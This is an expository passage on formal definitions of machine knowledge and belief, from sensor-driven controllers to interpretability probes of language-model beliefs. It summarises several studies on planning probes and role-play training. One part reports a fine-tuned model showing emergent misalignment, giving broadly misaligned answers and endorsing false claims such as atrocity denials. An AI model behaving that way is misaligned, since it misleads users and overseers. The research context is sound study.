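| Two local states count as the same if | At a reading of 3, the robot that never halts | It implements the program |
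|---|---|---|
| the sensor readings are equal | knows that it is in the goal | no |
| the controller takes the same action | does not know | yes |
| the controller would act the same after any future readings | does not know | yes |

This robot does the same thing whatever happens, so both behavioral descriptions put all its states into one cell. That cell includes position 0, so the robot never knows that it is in the goal, and the program never requires it to halt. A behavioral description cannot reveal information that a controller has but does not use.

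If we treat nearby activations as equal, an agent could know something without knowing that it knows it. This is because closeness is not transitive. State 1 may be close to state 2, and state 2 to state 3, while states 1 and 3 are far apart. Dividing the activations into a grid of boxes avoids this problem, but the agent's knowledge then depends on where we draw the lines. Rounding to the precision of the hardware is easier to defend, though it may leave nearly all states distinct.

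In a specification, it is usually best to define the controller's knowledge by the information the designer expects it to take into account, such as the sensor reading, and to fix that choice before training. If the controller has a learned memory, the designer must also decide whether to count everything it has observed or only what it has stored. A network that fails to act because it forgot a useful reading violates the program under the first definition but not under the second.

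### One unlikely run

Suppose that in every round lightning has a one-in-a-trillion chance of disturbing the robot's sensor, which may then show any number. Every reading can now occur at position 0, so the robot never knows that it is in the goal, and the only implementation of its program never halts.

The same problem arises with an ordinary camera model that adds unbounded Gaussian noise to every pixel, because every image can then occur in every situation. A robot in the wallpapered rooms would know nothing about the key from its camera, however faint the noise. Adding the noise to the model would take the robot from knowing everything about the room to knowing nothing, even if its network and the images it received stayed the same.

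The simplest reply is to leave out the runs with lightning. In the reduced system the robot then knows that it is in the goal, while in the full system it knows only that either it is in the goal or lightning has disturbed its sensor. The designer has to accept the remaining risk explicitly. Ranking the runs by how unlikely they are has the same effect without deleting any.

Degrees of belief also solve the problem, since a robot that halts when its belief reaches 0.95 can ignore the lightning. But a designer who replaces knowledge with a threshold loses the rule that an agent that knows each of 1,000 facts also knows that they are all true. If the agent instead assigns each fact a probability of 0.999 and the facts are independent, the probability that all are true is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Anyone writing a proof that combines many tests therefore has to track the total error.

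### A sensor that drifts

Suppose the thermometer, whose error is at most 1 degree, runs the program "if K(the temperature is at most 4), show a frost warning". It shows the warning at readings of 3 or less. After some years the sensor drifts and reads 2 degrees lower than it used to. In a room at 5 degrees it reads 3, so the warning appears.

An engineer would say that the device wrongly takes the temperature to be at most 4. We cannot say this in the original system, which has no point where the temperature is 5 and the reading is 3. If we add runs in which the sensor drifts by up to 2 degrees, a reading of 3 is compatible with temperatures from 2 to 6. The device then does not know that the temperature is at most 4, so it warns without the required knowledge. But it is still not mistaken about the temperature, since whatever an agent knows is true.

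We need both systems to describe the mistake. We can say that the device believes p if p is true at every point of the original system where the device has its present local state, and that this belief is false if p is false at the actual point of the larger system. At 5 degrees, the device falsely believes that the temperature is at most 4. The ranked runs of Halpern and Moses work this way if the runs without drift have rank 0, but they also cover readings that never occur without drift. Suppose the design allows temperatures down to −20, so a working sensor never shows less than −21. If the drifting sensor shows −23, no point of the original system matches, and under the first definition the device would believe everything, including contradictions. With ranks, its beliefs depend on the least unlikely runs that fit the reading.

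For a hand-built thermometer, the data sheet gives the original system. A trained controller often has no such document, and its training data may fit several contexts. Suppose all the data come from heated rooms, where the error never exceeded 1 degree. We could assume that the error is at most 1 degree everywhere, or that it is at most 1 degree in heated rooms and could be anything elsewhere. If the controller gives a wrong warning in an unheated shed, it has a false belief under the first assumption but only lacks knowledge under the second. Algorithmic knowledge avoids this choice, because if we count the warning as "yes", then Xp is true while p is false, which shows that the algorithm is not sound in the shed.

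### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Under the definition by runs, the cash machine whose lobby admits only customers with funds knows at each payout that the account has funds, but this knowledge does not help cause the payout. Some researchers therefore look for a system's beliefs among the internal representations that influence what it does.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for such a representation in a language model, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

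- **Accuracy:** what we decode is mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, beliefs would not help to explain its success.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, cover combinations of sentences, and do not change when we rephrase a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works in different subject areas, so we can apply it where we do not know the truth.
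- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Knowledge defined by runs is always true and consistent, and its definition is the same for every subject, but it need not meet the fourth condition, that the system uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Harding's requirement that a representation could in principle be wrong. Knowledge defined by runs cannot meet this requirement because it is always true.

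Accuracy and consistency are too weak on their own to identify belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on simple factual sentences. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Consistency is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" may be about as consistent as "this is true". Some evidence also counts against uniformity, because the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ between positive and negated sentences about the same cities.

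### Does the representation drive the action?

The clearest evidence of use comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network by reinforcement learning without giving it a model of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the player would next enter it and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that used the network's memory did much better than probes that used only the board.

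To test whether these representations affect behavior, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route when they made these changes in its last layer.

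| Route changed | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random vectors on the player's route varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, but the trained vectors succeeded almost every time. The box intervention in the first layer worked in only 56% of cases.

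Under the definition by runs, this network knows before its first move where every box will end up, provided it chooses its moves deterministically. Sokoban is deterministic and the network's input includes the whole board, so its local state then determines the rest of the run. By the same reasoning, the definition gives this knowledge to an untrained network whose moves look random. The probes detect something that training has added. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plan that the probes decoded came to match the later moves better. The network had received no new information about the puzzle but had computed for longer, and algorithmic knowledge is meant to capture the difference this makes.

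It is harder to show that a probe has found a belief about what is true. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained two kinds of probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They trained the first on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability, and the second on pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. Both kinds had the correct answer labelled as positive. They then tested both on the same new questions, using four models and three question sets. In all 12 combinations, the first kind chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's words, and the second kind chose it less often than the baseline.

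They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labeled by which one the model assigned a higher probability. On a set of science questions, these probes chose the correct answer in 70% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. The probes therefore seem to detect which answer the model favors. Similarly, in one model, adding a fixed vector meant to promote correct answers helped the wrong answer more when the model already favored it.

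This finding weakens the case for using such probes to find knowledge that the outputs do not show. It does not rule out belief, since a model that favors a wrong answer may have a false belief. Yu and colleagues mostly measured the model's preferences by having it choose from a list of options. Gekhman and colleagues did not use such a list for any of the output scores they compared with their probe. Part of the hidden knowledge in their study might therefore appear in the outputs if the models could choose from a list.

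### When words and representations disagree

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared probe readings with behavior in models that play historical figures. They used 15 characters and tested false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. On their probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented the false claims as the model's own statements, challenged those claims, and asked questions whose answers depended on them.

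The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The first teaches the model to imitate a character's answers. The second, Open Character Training, also teaches it to prefer answers in character and to describe itself as the character. The third produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The misaligned model was tested on different false statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is only approximate.

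| Training | Shift on the probe's scale | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the first kind of training, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers, but the probe's readings hardly changed and the model usually gave up the claims when challenged. The misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, yet its probe readings changed the most. A model's answers can therefore be a poor guide to how far training has changed its representation of truth. The probe is also an imperfect guide to behavior, since the model with Open Character Training defended its claims most often despite a smaller change in its readings. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe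 may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

Another way to separate belief from action is to find where in the network each becomes decodable. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a study of models trained to update on evidence, probes could decode beliefs at every position and depth tested. They could decode the choice only in the middle and late layers, and only once the model had seen the new options. This fits a process in which belief comes before choice, but decoding alone does not show that the choice depends on the belief.

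Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, without access to its internals, and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. They find that it does for highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability. Their test can show that belief is a useful summary of behavior, but not which internal state produces that behavior.

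### What each account can settle

The definition by runs limits what any probe can detect. Suppose a probe reads only the controller's local state and, in every run that can occur, answers "yes" only when p is true. Whenever it answers "yes", the controller knows p, by the same argument as for actions. So if the controller does not know p, no probe can reliably detect p from its state. For example, if a cash machine has no information about accounts, no probe could tell from its state whether Alice has funds. Experiments on the machine's internal representations could not establish this, because they cover only the cases tested.

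Interventions can distinguish controllers that are equivalent under the definition by runs. If we change the stored balance to zero in the lobby's cash machines, the one that checks the balance stops paying, while the one that only displays it still pays. But this experiment would not show whether the stored balance is up to date. To find that out, we have to ask whether the machine could be in the same state when the account is empty.
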